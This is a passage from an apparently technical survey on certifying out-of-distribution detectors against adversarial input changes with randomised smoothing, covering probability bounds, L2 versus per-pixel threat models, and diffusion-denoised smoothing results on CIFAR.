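*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines certified limits on confidence near unfamiliar images with low confidence far from the training data. It reports almost no loss in accuracy or in ordinary OOD detection.

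### Bounds on class probabilities from random noise

Randomised smoothing, which also underlies some robust prediction sets, can certify any classifier's average probabilities over noisy copies of an input. If a class has an average probability of p and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, a change of Euclidean length ε keeps that average between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, an average probability of 0.30 can rise to at most 0.68. An average of 0.01 can end up anywhere between 0.0004 and 0.092, so its contribution to the GEN sum can range from 0.46 to 0.78. Scores that depend heavily on small probabilities are therefore hard to certify in this way.

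Limits on the Euclidean length of a change are not directly comparable with limits on the change to each pixel. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8 on the 0 to 255 scale produces a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74 when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A certificate for a length of 0.25 covers equal changes to every value only up to about 1.2 on the 0 to 255 scale, though it also covers larger changes to a few pixels.

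*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for both prediction and certification as randomized smoothing's main weakness. As with robust prediction sets, most methods have to estimate the averages from random samples (*Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, 2023), so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

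*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applies smoothing to OOD scores without retraining the classifier. With smoothing, standard detectors had a guaranteed AUROC above zero when the Euclidean size of input changes was limited, unlike the ordinary networks in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests. This does not show that smoothing gives stronger protection, because the two kinds of certificate cover different changes. Adding a diffusion model to remove noise and a separate certified detector improved robust OOD detection by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 over earlier methods.
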